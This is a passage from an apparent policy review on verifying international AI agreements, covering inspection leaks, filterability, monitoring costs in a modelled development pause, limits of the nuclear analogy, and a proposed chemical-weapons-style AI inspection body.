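Leaks make inspection more harmful to an honest builder. If the harm outweighs the benefit of being believed, honest and dishonest builders will both refuse inspection, and an observer will learn almost nothing from a refusal. The problem is worse when the observer wants to know what share of a data center does military work. Under Daley's imaginary agreement, monitors might learn that secret by accident, but a test of civilian purpose has to reveal it.

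Daley proposes *filterability* as a remedy, meaning that a monitoring system should separate the fact it has to confirm from everything else and let the inspected party check what the system collected and kept. Researchers have shown they can limit leaks in six narrow tasks, but Daley says it is still conjecture that such methods would withstand a hostile state.

Harack (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks a system that could work on a large scale may take a few years of intense effort, and doubts that industry alone will reach the level of secrecy that states demand in arms control. These views are compatible with much of Daley's argument. He accepts that cryptographic tools can limit what a single report reveals, but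 points out that they cannot determine how much remaining doubt a government should tolerate. In 1963, for example, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from a seismologist.

Delay also has a downside. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two rival countries. The agreement can last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. As computers improve during the pause, a cheater could catch up with the frozen frontier faster, which leaves less time to respond. In one version of the model, with verified joint safety research, the agreement holds until about month 25, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about month 32. The exact months depend on Gan's assumptions, but they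 illustrate how cheaper monitoring could prolong an agreement without making it permanent.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Many proposals for checking AI borrow from nuclear inspections. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and much of it is hard to detect. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two cases differ, because it can supply concepts and because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

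The tests and the odds calculation carry over to AI fairly well because they are about evidence in general, but the measurements carry over badly. Inspectors can weigh uranium and determine its enrichment, and civilian demand almost disappears above a certain enrichment level. There is no comparable threshold for a model's skill at reading satellite images. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that methods for looking inside AI models have not reached that standard. Uranium also stays in one place unless someone moves it, whereas a developer can copy a model to a classified network in hours and leave the original where it was.

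The National Institute for Public Policy, a Washington research group, concludes that arms control based on counting and capping weapons does not suit AI, because countries are competing over chips, factories, skilled people and energy. This is a strong objection to counting and capping AI models like warheads, but a weaker one to monitoring chips, which are physical objects that few companies can make.

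AMC Insights (2026) proposes an AI body modeled partly on the treaty organization that inspects chemical plants, because chemicals, like AI, are a large civilian industry with trade secrets. The body would watch electricity use, chip exports and patterns in cloud computing. Unusual readings would automatically trigger an inspection, so that inspections don't depend on governments accusing each other, which they seldom do when the suspect has a powerful ally. An unusual reading would still need an explanation, because a data center's power use might suddenly double after its operator won a military contract or released a popular chatbot.

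Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments may do better to agree on how they use AI than on what they may build. Governments could then judge one another by actions with visible effects, without inspecting the code. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge the drawback that a violation becomes known only after it has harmed someone.
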